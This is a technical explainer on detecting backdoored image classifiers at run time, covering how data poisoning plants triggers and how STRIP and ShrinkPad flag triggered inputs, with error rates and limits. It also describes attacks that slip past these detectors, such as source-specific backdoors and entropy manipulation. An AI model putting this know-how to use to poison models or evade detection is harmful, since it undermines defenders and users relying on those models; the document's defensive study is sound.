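# Detecting backdoored neural networks at run time by perturbing inputs: STRIP, ShrinkPad and SCALE-UP compared

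## Backdoored networks and the job of a run-time detector

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour that someone hides in a neural network during training and that appears only when an input contains a secret signal, the trigger. An image classifier is a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual backdoor makes it assign any picture with the trigger to a class the attacker chose, the target label, while it classifies all other pictures normally. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a network that recognised American road signs but classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on it. They stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

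Such a network can reach its user by ordinary routes. Training is expensive, so many organisations pay an outside firm to do it or adapt a network they have downloaded. Those that train their own often collect the data from sources they cannot check. Some owners also plant a backdoor without hostile intent, as a watermark to prove later that a model or dataset is theirs.

STRIP, ShrinkPad and SCALE-UP detect triggered inputs while a network is in use by altering each incoming image and observing the effect on the prediction. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the image with other images, ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size, and *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies its pixel values.

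### How the backdoor gets in

The commonest route is data poisoning. The attacker takes some training images, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the target label and puts them back among the rest. For a large family of triggers one formula describes the stamping:

x' = (1 − m)x + mt

Here x is the clean image, t the trigger pattern and x' the poisoned image. The mask m has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays; where m is 1, the trigger replaces it; and for values in between, the two mix. For example, suppose a white trigger pixel of brightness 1 is placed over a dark pixel of brightness 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. With m = 1, the result is 1, which is white. With m = 0.1, it is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, a change few people would notice.

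Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total error over the clean images with their true labels and the poisoned images with the target label. The poisoned images may show anything, but they all contain the trigger, so the network lowers its error by associating the trigger with the target label. In one of their road-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present, while the trigger did not affect the other neurons.

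An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a small share of the training images. Gao and colleagues stamped a small square on 600 of 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, or 1.2%, and the trained network assigned the target label to 99.86% of triggered digits. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, achieved a success rate above 80% in face recognition with 115 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000.

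Users usually check a new network by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training. Those images are clean, meaning they don't contain the trigger, so a backdoor barely affects the result. The backdoored digit classifier of Gao and colleagues scored 98.86% on clean digits, slightly better than the 98.62% of a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, and the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than without a backdoor. Testing would expose the backdoor only if the test images included the trigger, which can have any shape, size, colour or position.

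The road-sign results are less clear-cut. With the yellow square as trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%, while the network misread 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attack's target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. Per-class accuracy can therefore show signs of an attack. However, a user would need an honestly trained network for comparison to recognise the drop as unusual, and a user who had one would have little need for the suspect network.

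The standard measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) defines it as the share of triggered test images, excluding those already in the target class, that receive the target label. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead defines the rate over all test images. Under that definition, an accurate network with no backdoor would score about 10% on ten equally common classes.

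### Six attacks

Researchers test detectors against a fairly stable set of attacks, which differ mainly in what the trigger looks like.

- **BadNets**, the attack of Gu and colleagues, puts a small patch in the image. The mask is 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else.
- **Blended**, from Chen and colleagues, lays a transparent picture over the whole image, for instance a faint Hello Kitty cartoon over a face. The mask has the same fractional value at every pixel.
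- **Label-Consistent**, from Turner and colleagues, leaves all labels correct, so that a person who checks the training data finds no stop sign filed under speed limits. The attacker poisons only images of the target class and first distorts them slightly, which makes them hard to recognise and pushes the network to rely on the trigger. Without that distortion the method mostly fails: even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class.
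- **TUAP**, short for targeted universal adversarial perturbation, uses a pattern that the attacker has computed, with the help of a clean network, to push any image towards the target class even before poisoning.
- **WaNet**, which Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced in *WaNet*, adds no pattern. It bends the image by a small, smooth distortion, the same one each time.
- **ISSBA** is the attack of *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020). Its trigger is an invisible pattern that differs from image to image, and a neural network generates it with a technique for hiding information in pictures.

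The name TUAP is used for attacks with two different kinds of trigger. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) devised TUAP for video in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, with a patch in the bottom right corner of the frame as the trigger. Its success rate was 82.2% on a dataset where the method of Turner and colleagues reached 1.1%. Guo and colleagues, who use TUAP to compare detectors on still images, describe its trigger as a pattern the size of the whole image, so their TUAP results apply to that kind of trigger.

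WaNet and ISSBA do not fit the mask formula, since neither stamps a single pattern t. Guo and colleagues cover them with a more general form, x' = x + g(x), where g(x) is whatever the attack adds to the image x. For a patch or an overlay, g(x) = m(t − x), which reduces to the mask formula. For WaNet, g(x) is the difference between the warped image and the original, so the pixels that change depend on the image even though the warp is fixed. People have trouble seeing this change. In Nguyen and Tran's inspection test, participants misjudged 28% of a mixture of clean and warped images, compared with at most 7.7% for four older attacks.

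### Judging the model, cleaning the input, flagging the input

A defender who cannot trust a network can step in at several points, and the literature often runs them together.

Some defenses check the model before anyone uses it. Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images to each class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor. The check gives a single result for the whole network, and a defender who has the weights can then repair it, for example by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean images.

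Another job is to alter every image before prediction in a way that should disable a trigger, then accept whatever the network predicts. This does not reveal whether an attack took place, and it may lower accuracy on clean images, since they are altered too.

A run-time detector's job is to check each input that arrives during use and flag it if it carries a trigger. Guo and colleagues compare such a detector to a firewall, which can block malicious inputs and help to trace them. They also warn that the detector does not remove the backdoor. Protection therefore depends on the detector catching every triggered input.

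Nguyen and Tran group cleaning and flagging together as testing-time defences, which makes sense because the same alteration can serve both purposes. If it disables the trigger, the prediction on the altered image is a cleaned prediction, and the input can be flagged if that prediction differs from the one on the original image. ShrinkPad's alteration can be used in both ways. Cleaning and flagging still need different tests, since the first should be judged by whether the final label is right and the second by whether the alarm is right.

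### What the defender has to work with

The defender has little access to the model at run time. In the case Guo and colleagues consider, a company rents a classifier over the internet. It has black-box access, meaning it can send images and read the answers but cannot see or change the weights. Some services return a probability for every class, while others return only the winning label. STRIP needs the probabilities. ShrinkPad and SCALE-UP can use labels alone, so they work with more services.

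A detector may also need clean samples, which are images known to be free of triggers. Gao and colleagues assume the user has kept a small collection of them. SCALE-UP can run without any, and a second version uses a small number from each class (100 per class in its main tests).

The defender has no triggered images in advance when setting up any of these detectors. As Gao and colleagues point out, an attacker has no reason to hand over poisoned data, so the defender cannot train a second classifier to tell triggered images from clean ones. The defender must instead set the alarm threshold using clean images or a guess. Clean images let the defender choose the false-alarm rate, but the share of attacks missed at that setting depends on a trigger the defender has never seen.

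### Counting the errors

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. Its false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of triggered inputs it lets through. Gao and colleagues call these the false rejection rate (FRR) and the false acceptance rate (FAR), terms borrowed from access control.

Suppose four clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four triggered images score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags one of the four clean images and misses one of the four triggered images, so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate are both 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but increases the miss rate to 50%.

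Because moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other, researchers often report a number that does not depend on the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. The eight images above make 16 pairs of one triggered and one clean image. The triggered image scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give clean inputs higher suspicion scores than triggered ones.

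AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors but less informative about how they perform in use. An operator runs a detector at one threshold, normally one that gives few false alarms, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at that threshold. Computing AUROC or the miss rate also requires triggered images, so both measure performance only against the attacks that researchers tried.

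### Suspicious stability and suspicious change

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot look for it directly. The three detectors instead rely on the fact that changing an image affects a trigger differently from ordinary content. A network labels a clean stop sign by its shape, colour and lettering, but when the trigger is present, a successful backdoor overrides these features. An alteration that harms the content more than the trigger, or the reverse, should therefore separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

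STRIP and SCALE-UP are meant to disrupt an image's content. STRIP blends the image with others, and SCALE-UP makes it several times brighter. These changes should alter the prediction for a clean image, while a triggered image should keep receiving the target label, so a prediction that is too stable is suspicious. ShrinkPad is meant to disrupt the trigger instead. Shrinking and padding the image moves a trigger patch away from its position in training but leaves content such as a stop sign recognisable, so a prediction that changes is suspicious.

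STRIP and SCALE-UP treat a prediction that stays the same after the input is altered as evidence of a trigger, while ShrinkPad treats it as evidence against one. These interpretations are compatible because the methods alter the input differently. STRIP and SCALE-UP assume that their alterations disrupt the input's content more than the trigger, and ShrinkPad assumes the opposite. STRIP and SCALE-UP can therefore miss a trigger that their alterations disrupt, whereas ShrinkPad can miss one that survives.

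| | Too stable (STRIP, SCALE-UP) | Changes (ShrinkPad) |
|---|---|---|
| The alteration should spoil | the ordinary content | the trigger |
| False alarm | a clean image keeps its label anyway | a clean image loses its label |
| Miss | the trigger stops working | the trigger goes on working |

A small opaque patch in a fixed corner fits both assumptions, because it can be strong enough to survive blending and still depend on its position. Most early work on backdoors used triggers roughly like this. Guo and colleagues attribute the failures of earlier black-box detectors largely to hidden assumptions of this kind, such as that the trigger is the same for every image or never moves. WaNet and ISSBA spread the trigger across the whole image, so any change to the content also changes the trigger. Whether a detector works then depends on which of the two is disrupted first.

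## STRIP: blending the input with other images

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", exploits the fact that the usual backdoor trigger is input-agnostic, meaning it works on any input. Most attackers want such a trigger because they can put a sticker on a road sign but cannot control the light, the angle or the rest of the scene. The trigger should still determine the prediction when a defender overlays another image on the input. Gao and colleagues conclude that the stronger an attack is, the easier it is to detect.

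The STRIP paper demonstrates the idea on a network with a backdoor that turns any handwritten digit with a small square in the corner into a 7. When a clean 8 was blended in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predicted digit changed from blend to blend. With the square added to the same 8, the network predicted 7 for all four blends. The contrast was the same when three other digits were each blended with 1,000 random ones.

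An experiment in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), a study of how backdoors affect a network's internal representations, independently supports the assumption. The experiment put a trigger on random images that belonged to no class, and backdoored road-sign networks assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target label.

### The algorithm

For each incoming image x, STRIP goes through five steps:

1. Draw N images at random from the clean images that the user has kept.
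2. Superimpose each of them on x, which gives N blends.
3. Run the network on every blend and record its softmax output, the list of class probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Compute the Shannon entropy of each output, and average the N values.
5. Flag x if the average is at or below a threshold.

The network also classifies x itself, so the user receives a prediction along with the verdict on the input. STRIP uses neither the true label of x nor the labels of the images it draws.

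Gao and colleagues blend images with addWeighted, a function from the image-processing library OpenCV, but do not give the weights, so anyone repeating the tests has to look for them in their published code. The function takes a separate weight for each image. In the linear blend shown in OpenCV's tutorial (copy on ccoderun.ca), the two weights add up to 1. If both are 0.5, blending a trigger pixel of brightness 1 in the corner of one digit with a black pixel of brightness 0 in the same corner of another gives 0.5, so the trigger keeps its shape and place but loses half its contrast. If both weights were 1, the pixel would stay at 1. The weights therefore affect how strongly the trigger appears in the blended image, and a network that responds to a full-strength trigger may not respond to a fainter one.

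For text, Gao and colleagues suggest removing a random part of the input instead of blending it, then checking whether the prediction stays the same. A later version called STRIP-ViTA covers text and audio.

### What the entropy score measures

Shannon entropy is a measure of uncertainty. If the network gives class i the probability y_i for the nth blend, and there are M classes, the entropy of that prediction is

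H_n = −(y_1 log₂ y_1 + y_2 log₂ y_2 + … + y_M log₂ y_M)

This is 0 if the network puts all its probability on one class and 1 if it divides it evenly between two. The maximum is log₂ M, which is 3.32 for ten classes, and the network reaches it by giving every class the same probability. The score of the input is the average over the blends:

H = (H_1 + H_2 + … + H_N) / N

H is the average uncertainty of the network's predictions, measured separately for each blend. It does not compare labels across blends, so a set of confident predictions gives a low score even if the predicted labels all differ. Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, and their demonstration with the digit 8 shows predicted labels that vary.

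For example, take a ten-class network and N = 4. Suppose the network labels the four blends of a clean image 5, 3, 0 and 8, each time with a probability of 0.991 for the chosen label and 0.001 for each of the other nine. The entropy of each prediction is

−0.991 × log₂ 0.991 − 9 × 0.001 × log₂ 0.001 = 0.013 + 0.090 = 0.10

The image therefore scores 0.10. If the four blends of a triggered image all receive the label 7, again with a probability of 0.991, that image also scores 0.10. STRIP cannot distinguish the two images, even though the blends of the first all received different labels. With a threshold of 0.28, one of those Gao and colleagues used, it would flag both.

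Averaging the four predictions before taking the entropy would capture the spread of labels. For the clean image, the average prediction gives 0.2485 to each of the four labels and 0.001 to each of the other six classes, and its entropy is 2.06. For the triggered image, the entropy is still 0.10. The entropy of an average prediction is never lower than the average of the entropies, and the gap between the two measures how much the predictions disagree. STRIP's score does not include this gap because it uses only the average of the entropies.

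Papers do not always distinguish between the two formulas. For example, *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* describes STRIP as computing the entropy of the average prediction. A detector built from that description would give the clean image in the example a high score and accept it, so error rates measured with one version may not hold for the other.

Under the original formula, a clean image scores high only if the network's predictions for its blends are uncertain. This is reasonable to expect, since a blend of a cat and a lorry looks like nothing in the training data, but it depends on the network. On one of Gao and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, clean images scored 0.97 on average, about the entropy of an even split between two classes. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the average was only 0.196, about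 the entropy of a 97-to-3 split. The digit network's predictions were thus fairly confident for most blends of clean digits, which leaves less room between clean and triggered scores.

STRIP can also fail when a network's outputs are not confident enough. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) describes a test of STRIP on networks trained to perform well on small subgroups of the data. This training requires strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. No threshold caught the triggered inputs without also catching clean ones. The paper's explanation is that these networks never give very confident outputs, so entropy is high for every kind of input.

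### Setting the threshold from clean images

Gao and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images. They score a set of these images, assume the scores follow a normal distribution, and choose the threshold so that the share of clean scores expected to fall below it equals the chosen false alarm rate.

Their CIFAR-10 network with a small trigger, which they call trigger b, gives a concrete case. Its clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a false alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of about

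0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27

Gao and colleagues report 0.28. For another CIFAR-10 network, with a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.31, the same calculation gives 0.39, and they report 0.38.

Each network needs its own threshold. The digit network's clean scores had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. Assuming a normal distribution, STRIP would flag about 87% of clean digits if a defender used the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.28. Gao and colleagues see it as an advantage that STRIP's threshold comes from the deployed network itself. Neural Cleanse uses one general threshold, and they argue that its users would have to train reference networks to find it, which defeats the purpose of outsourcing the training.

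The normal distribution is only an approximation, since it allows negative values and entropy cannot be negative. On MNIST, the mean entropy is 2.65 standard deviations above zero, so the fitted curve places about 0.4% of clean digits below zero. For the square trigger, Gao and colleagues left out their strictest setting because the threshold came out negative.

A defender can avoid the assumption by using the clean scores directly. BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip*, an implementation of STRIP in a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences, records the smallest and largest entropy among the clean samples and flags any input outside that range. The upper limit is an addition to the original method, which treats only low scores as suspicious. However, a single odd image among the clean samples can set either limit. The lowest score also tends to fall as the defender adds more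 clean images, whereas the 1st percentile is more stable.

### The tests of 2019

The main tests used small networks, with 80,758 parameters for MNIST and 308,394 for CIFAR-10. For each of four triggers, Gao and colleagues scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with N = 100 blends per image. One MNIST trigger was a square of nine pixels, or 1.15% of the image, and the other was a heart-shaped drawing as large as the image. The CIFAR-10 triggers, the small trigger b and the large trigger c, came from earlier work. The attack success rate was above 99.8% for all four triggers.

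| Dataset and trigger | Clean entropy: mean (standard deviation) | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 (0.074) | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, full-size heart | 0.189 (0.071) | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger b | 0.97 (0.30) | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger c | 1.11 (0.31) | 0.38 | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, STRIP caught every triggered image, even when the researchers lowered the false alarm rate to 0.5%. With trigger b, the lowest score of any clean image was 0.029 and the highest score of any triggered image was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹. With trigger c, the two values were 0.092 and 0.005. Gao and colleagues also report 0% error for both clean and triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs with 43 classes, so some threshold separated all the images they tested. A defender who sets the threshold for a 1% false alarm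 rate should still expect to flag about one clean image in a hundred, because that threshold lies well above the lowest clean scores.

STRIP did worse with the square on MNIST, missing 1.85% of the triggered digits (37 out of 2,000) at a false alarm rate of 1%. The miss rate fell to 1.1% at a false alarm rate of 2%, and to 0.75% at 3%. Gao and colleagues write that a false alarm rate of 1% always kept the miss rate below 1%. This is true of the average over the four triggers, (1.85 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.46%, but not of the square on MNIST. They also compare this average with the 5.74% miss rate of SentiNet, another run-time detector. The two figures come from different datasets, so the comparison doesn't show which detector is better.

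STRIP did better on the same digits with a deeper, eight-layer network, missing none of the triggered digits at a false alarm rate of 1% and 0.03% at a rate of 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, at 1% false alarms, it missed 0.6% of triggered images with a shallow network of two convolutional layers and 0% with a deeper one. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger network memorises the trigger more firmly and learns each class in more detail, so blending changes its predictions more when the input is clean. But their shallow CIFAR-10 network classified only about 70% of clean images correctly, and the deeper one about 87%, so the comparison does not separate the effect of depth from that of accuracy.

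Some of the misses were harmless. Gao and colleagues looked at ten triggered images that STRIP let through on the shallow CIFAR-10 network. Only four of them received the target label, "horse". In the other six, the trigger had failed even without blending, and three of those images received their correct label. A miss rate counts all ten as errors, so it somewhat overstates how many successful attacks get past the detector.

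### How many blends are enough

Every blend requires another query to the network, so a defender wants N to be as small as possible. On CIFAR-10 with trigger c, Gao and colleagues varied N from 2 to 100 and found that about 10 blends were enough to separate all clean images from all triggered ones.

A defender cannot run that test without triggered images, so the STRIP paper proposes a rule that needs only clean ones. The defender increases N until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops falling much. In the paper's example, this happened at around N = 8.

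The rule works because two sources of variation contribute to the scores. Clean images differ from one another in how uncertain their blends are on average, and more blends do nothing to reduce that. The score of a single image also depends on which images STRIP happens to draw, and this part of the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The standard deviation of the scores is therefore

√(a² + b²/N)

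where a is the standard deviation between images and b the standard deviation between blends of the same image. Take a = 0.3 and b = 0.6 as an illustration. The formula gives 0.52 for N = 2, 0.35 for N = 10 and 0.31 for N = 100, so the first eight extra blends achieve far more than the next ninety.

This affects detection by changing the threshold. With a mean clean score of 0.97 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the same illustrative values give a threshold of −0.24 for N = 2. Entropy is never negative, so the detector would not flag any input. The threshold is 0.14 for N = 10 and 0.26 for N = 100. Images with trigger c never scored above 0.005 in the main test, so a threshold of 0.14 would be ample for them. A trigger that sometimes fails after blending leaves a smaller margin, and the defender cannot know in advance which kind of trigger the attacker has chosen. The rule only shows when the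 clean scores have settled down, so the defender cannot use it to determine whether N is large enough for a particular trigger.

### Faint, large and central triggers

A trigger can be hard to see and still dominate the prediction. Gao and colleagues increased the transparency of trigger b from 50% to 90% (m = 0.1 in the mask formula) and set the false alarm rate at 0.5%. STRIP caught every triggered image up to 80% transparency and missed 0.10% at 90%, where the attack still had a success rate of 99.93%. At 90%, the highest entropy among the triggered images rose to 0.62, above the threshold of 0.22, so the faint trigger occasionally failed to control the prediction after another image was blended in.

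Trigger size made little difference in these tests, as the results for the heart and trigger c show. Gao and colleagues present this as an advantage over SentiNet, which cuts out the region of an image that matters most for the prediction and pastes it onto other images. If the trigger fills most of the image, SentiNet cuts out most of the image too, and the test no longer isolates the trigger. STRIP avoids this problem because it does not have to locate the trigger. Gao and colleagues also found that STRIP still worked on networks with several triggers. This fits STRIP's logic, because each trigger alone still overrides the content of any image.

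STRIP has done less well in later tests against triggers that are both large and faint. In *NCCR* (2025), which compares STRIP with a newer method on CIFAR-10, STRIP had a detection score of 0.9884 against the small patch of BadNets but 0.7416 against the full-image overlay of Blended. The 2019 transparency tests used only a small trigger, so they did not cover this case.

The trigger's position also matters, though researchers disagree about how much. The heart on MNIST covered the whole image, digit included, yet STRIP missed none of the triggered digits at a false alarm rate of 1%, and only 1.5% of them at a rate of 0.5%. This contradicts the general rule in *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), a survey, which states that STRIP works if the trigger is in a corner or at least does not overlap much with the main content, and fails otherwise because blending changes the trigger's texture.

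The survey's explanation does fit other cases. The corner of a handwritten-digit image is nearly always black, so blending adds almost nothing to a trigger there. In the middle, the strokes of the second digit run across the trigger and change its pattern. *MISA* (2021), which proposes a rival detector, shows examples where the network no longer responded to the trigger after a triggered image was blended with a clean one. For some triggers on the main part of a road sign, the triggered images had higher entropy than the clean ones, whereas STRIP relies on them having lower entropy. Changing the threshold cannot solve that problem. An upper limit like the one in BackdoorBench could catch some of these inputs if their scores exceed those of all the clean samples.

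These results suggest that a trigger's size, transparency and position affect STRIP's performance mainly by changing whether the trigger still works after blending. The attack success rate on unblended images is not enough to predict this, as the trigger at 90% transparency showed. Weak backdoors are harder to detect for the same reason. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found that STRIP clearly separated triggered from clean inputs when the attack success rate was high, but that their scores overlapped substantially when it was low.

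### Source-specific backdoors

STRIP relies on the trigger working with any content, but the trigger of a source-specific backdoor works only on inputs from classes that the attacker chose. For example, a backdoored network might misclassify stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs but classify all other signs with the same sticker correctly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is not effective against source-specific backdoors and leave the problem to future work.

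*Demon in the Variant* explains why. A network with a source-specific backdoor gives the target label only when it detects both the trigger and the features of the source class. Blending leaves much of the trigger in place but mixes the features of the stop sign with those of another sign. The condition for the backdoor is no longer fully met, so the network's predictions become uncertain, as they do for a blended clean image.

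The network in that study assigned 97% of triggered images from the source class to the target label, but only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. On GTSRB, the entropy scores of triggered and clean images overlapped so much that *Demon in the Variant* concludes STRIP could not clearly distinguish them. The overlap was smaller on CIFAR-10, probably because CIFAR-10 has fewer classes. STRIP draws the images it blends in at random from all classes, and the backdoor is most likely to survive a blend if the second image also comes from the source class. If all classes are equally common, about 10 of 100 random images come from the source class on CIFAR-10, but only two or three on GTSRB.

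By a rough calculation, this helps the defender little. If blends with source-class images have an entropy of 0 and all other blends average 0.97, like those of a clean image, the triggered input would score 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.87 with ten classes and 0.95 with 43. Both values are far above a threshold of 0.28 and well within the normal range for clean images.

The researchers then gave STRIP the source class, which a real defender would have to guess, and blended each input only with images from that class. Detection improved, but on GTSRB a threshold that caught 95% of triggered inputs still flagged 54.2% of clean ones. Two images of the same kind of sign do not line up exactly, so blending them can still destroy some of the features that the backdoor requires. Choosing the images more carefully is therefore not enough. *Februus*, which describes a later defence that tries to remove the trigger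 from the input, claims the first successful result against this type of backdoor.

### Entropy manipulation

Gao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector. The attacker trains the network so that triggered images, once blended, no longer produce the confident, low-entropy predictions that STRIP detects. The trigger still works on unblended images, which is all the attacker needs.

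In a test on CIFAR-10 with trigger c, a network backdoored by this attack gave triggered images the target label 99.95% of the time, only slightly less than the 100% for the ordinary backdoor. Its accuracy on clean images was also slightly lower, at 86.61% compared with 87.34%. The scores of clean and triggered inputs had similar distributions, so no threshold could separate them well.

But the manipulation also raised the scores of clean images. They all scored above 3.0, compared with an average of 1.11 on the network with the ordinary backdoor. The maximum for ten classes is 3.32, and a network that divided its probability evenly among eight of them would score 3.0. The clean images' scores also no longer followed a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues saw the same abnormal pattern on GTSRB.

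A defender can notice abnormally high clean scores before using the network, because STRIP uses the scores of clean images to set its threshold. These scores give the defender a reason to reject the network, but they don't reveal which inputs contain the trigger. The warning sign is also absent if an attack doesn't make the clean scores abnormally high, and *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) later reported such an attack, which still made clean and triggered scores overlap.

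## ShrinkPad: shrinking the input and padding it back

STRIP relies on triggers that keep working when the rest of the image changes. Many of the same triggers stop working when they move slightly or change size, and ShrinkPad exploits this weakness. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) pointed out that most attacks until then used a static trigger, one with the same place and appearance in training and in use, and asked whether it would still work if it differed a little in use. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) published a shorter version as *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, which later papers usually cite for ShrinkPad.

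### Moving and dimming the trigger

Li and colleagues describe a trigger by its location and its appearance. They draw the smallest box that contains the whole trigger. The location is the position of the box's bottom right pixel, and the appearance is the colour and arrangement of the trigger pixels inside the box.

The researchers planted BadNets backdoors in two standard image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The trigger was a 3 × 3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images. When they moved the square by two or three pixels in the test images, less than a tenth of the image's width, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%.

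They then moved the square back to its original position and changed its colour. The grey pixels originally had a value of 128 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Darker values made the attack success rate fall sharply, while brighter ones made no difference. Guo and colleagues later used this result as the starting point for SCALE-UP. Li and colleagues did not draw a general rule from it, since a trigger's appearance can change in many other ways.

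The training procedure probably contributed to the trigger's sensitivity to position. It padded each image by four pixels and cut out a random window of the original size, as most people do when training on CIFAR-10, so that the network would learn to recognise objects wherever they appeared. It added the trigger after this step, so the objects moved around during training while the trigger stayed in its corner, and the network did not need to recognise a displaced trigger.

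An attacker who only supplies poisoned images cannot keep the trigger in one place during training. The victim crops the images after the attacker has added the trigger, so the trigger moves with the rest of the image, and the resulting backdoor may well tolerate small shifts. Li, Ya and colleagues (2023) note that most existing code adds the trigger at the end of image processing. Their *BackdoorBox*, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences, lets users add it earlier to simulate realistic attacks. Results for ShrinkPad on networks trained with the trigger in only one place may therefore be too optimistic.

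### Shrinking, padding and counting the positions

A defender who does not know where the trigger is cannot move it separately, but can move the whole image. ShrinkPad does this in three steps:

1. Shrink the image by a few pixels in each direction. The method uses bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its nearest neighbours in the original.
2. Place the shrunk image at a random position in a black frame of the original size.
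3. Run the network on the result.

The only setting is the number of pixels to remove. ShrinkPad-4, for example, shrinks a 32 × 32 image to 28 × 28. The defender needs no clean images.

Shrinking an image by four pixels leaves four spare columns and four spare rows to fill with padding. From 0 to 4 of the columns can go to the left of the image, and from 0 to 4 of the rows can go above it, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible positions. A trigger in the bottom right corner stays there only if all the spare columns go to the left and all the spare rows go on top, which happens 4% of the time if every position is equally likely. In general, shrinking by s pixels allows (s + 1)² positions, so with s = 2 there are nine, and the trigger stays in its corner 11% of the time.

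Li and colleagues measured how often attacks still succeeded at both settings. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10, and the accuracy column shows the network's accuracy with no defense and with ShrinkPad-4.

| Network and attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success, no defence | After ShrinkPad-2 | After ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, BadNets | 91.9 → 87.6 | 100 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| VGG-19, Blended | 91.5 → 88.3 | 100 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
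| VGG-19, Label-Consistent | 91.3 → 87.5 | 95.6 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-34, BadNets | 94.1 → 91.4 | 100 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-34, Blended | 93.1 → 90.6 | 100 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-34, Label-Consistent | 93.1 → 89.9 | 98.7 | 24.2 | 4.8 |

With a shrinkage of two pixels, every attack succeeded more often than the 11% expected if triggers worked only in the exact corner. The triggers must therefore have worked in some neighbouring positions too. If a trigger worked whenever it was at most one pixel off in each direction, four of the nine possible positions, or 44%, would activate it. The Blended attack on VGG-19 had a success rate close to that, 40.8%. The Label-Consistent attack on the same network succeeded at about the rate expected if six of the nine positions worked.

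With a shrinkage of four pixels, BadNets and Blended succeeded less than 4% of the time, the rate expected if the trigger worked whenever padding returned it to its corner. Some of these successes were probably ordinary mistakes. The VGG-19 network with the BadNets backdoor misclassified 12.4% of clean images after ShrinkPad-4, and if those errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, about 1.4% of images would receive the target label. The attack's measured success rate was barely higher, at 1.6%. So the trigger seems to have usually failed even when it landed in its corner, presumably because its size had also changed. Shrinking reduces a three-pixel-wide square to about 2.6 pixels and blends its edge into the surrounding picture.

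### What the 2020 tests covered

All the triggers in these tests suited ShrinkPad. The BadNets trigger was a 3 × 3 square of black and white pixels. For the Blended attack, Li and colleagues used a similar square at 20% opacity instead of the image-wide overlay that Chen and colleagues had introduced, so the low success rates for Blended apply only to a small, faint patch.

They also tested a simpler alteration, mirroring the image from left to right. This moves a trigger from the bottom right corner to the bottom left, and it reduced the success rates of BadNets and Blended to about 1% while lowering clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The success rate of the Label-Consistent attack stayed at 95.7% on VGG-19 and 98.8% on ResNet-34 because its trigger is symmetrical and mirroring leaves it unchanged. ShrinkPad still worked against this attack because it moves symmetrical triggers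 too.

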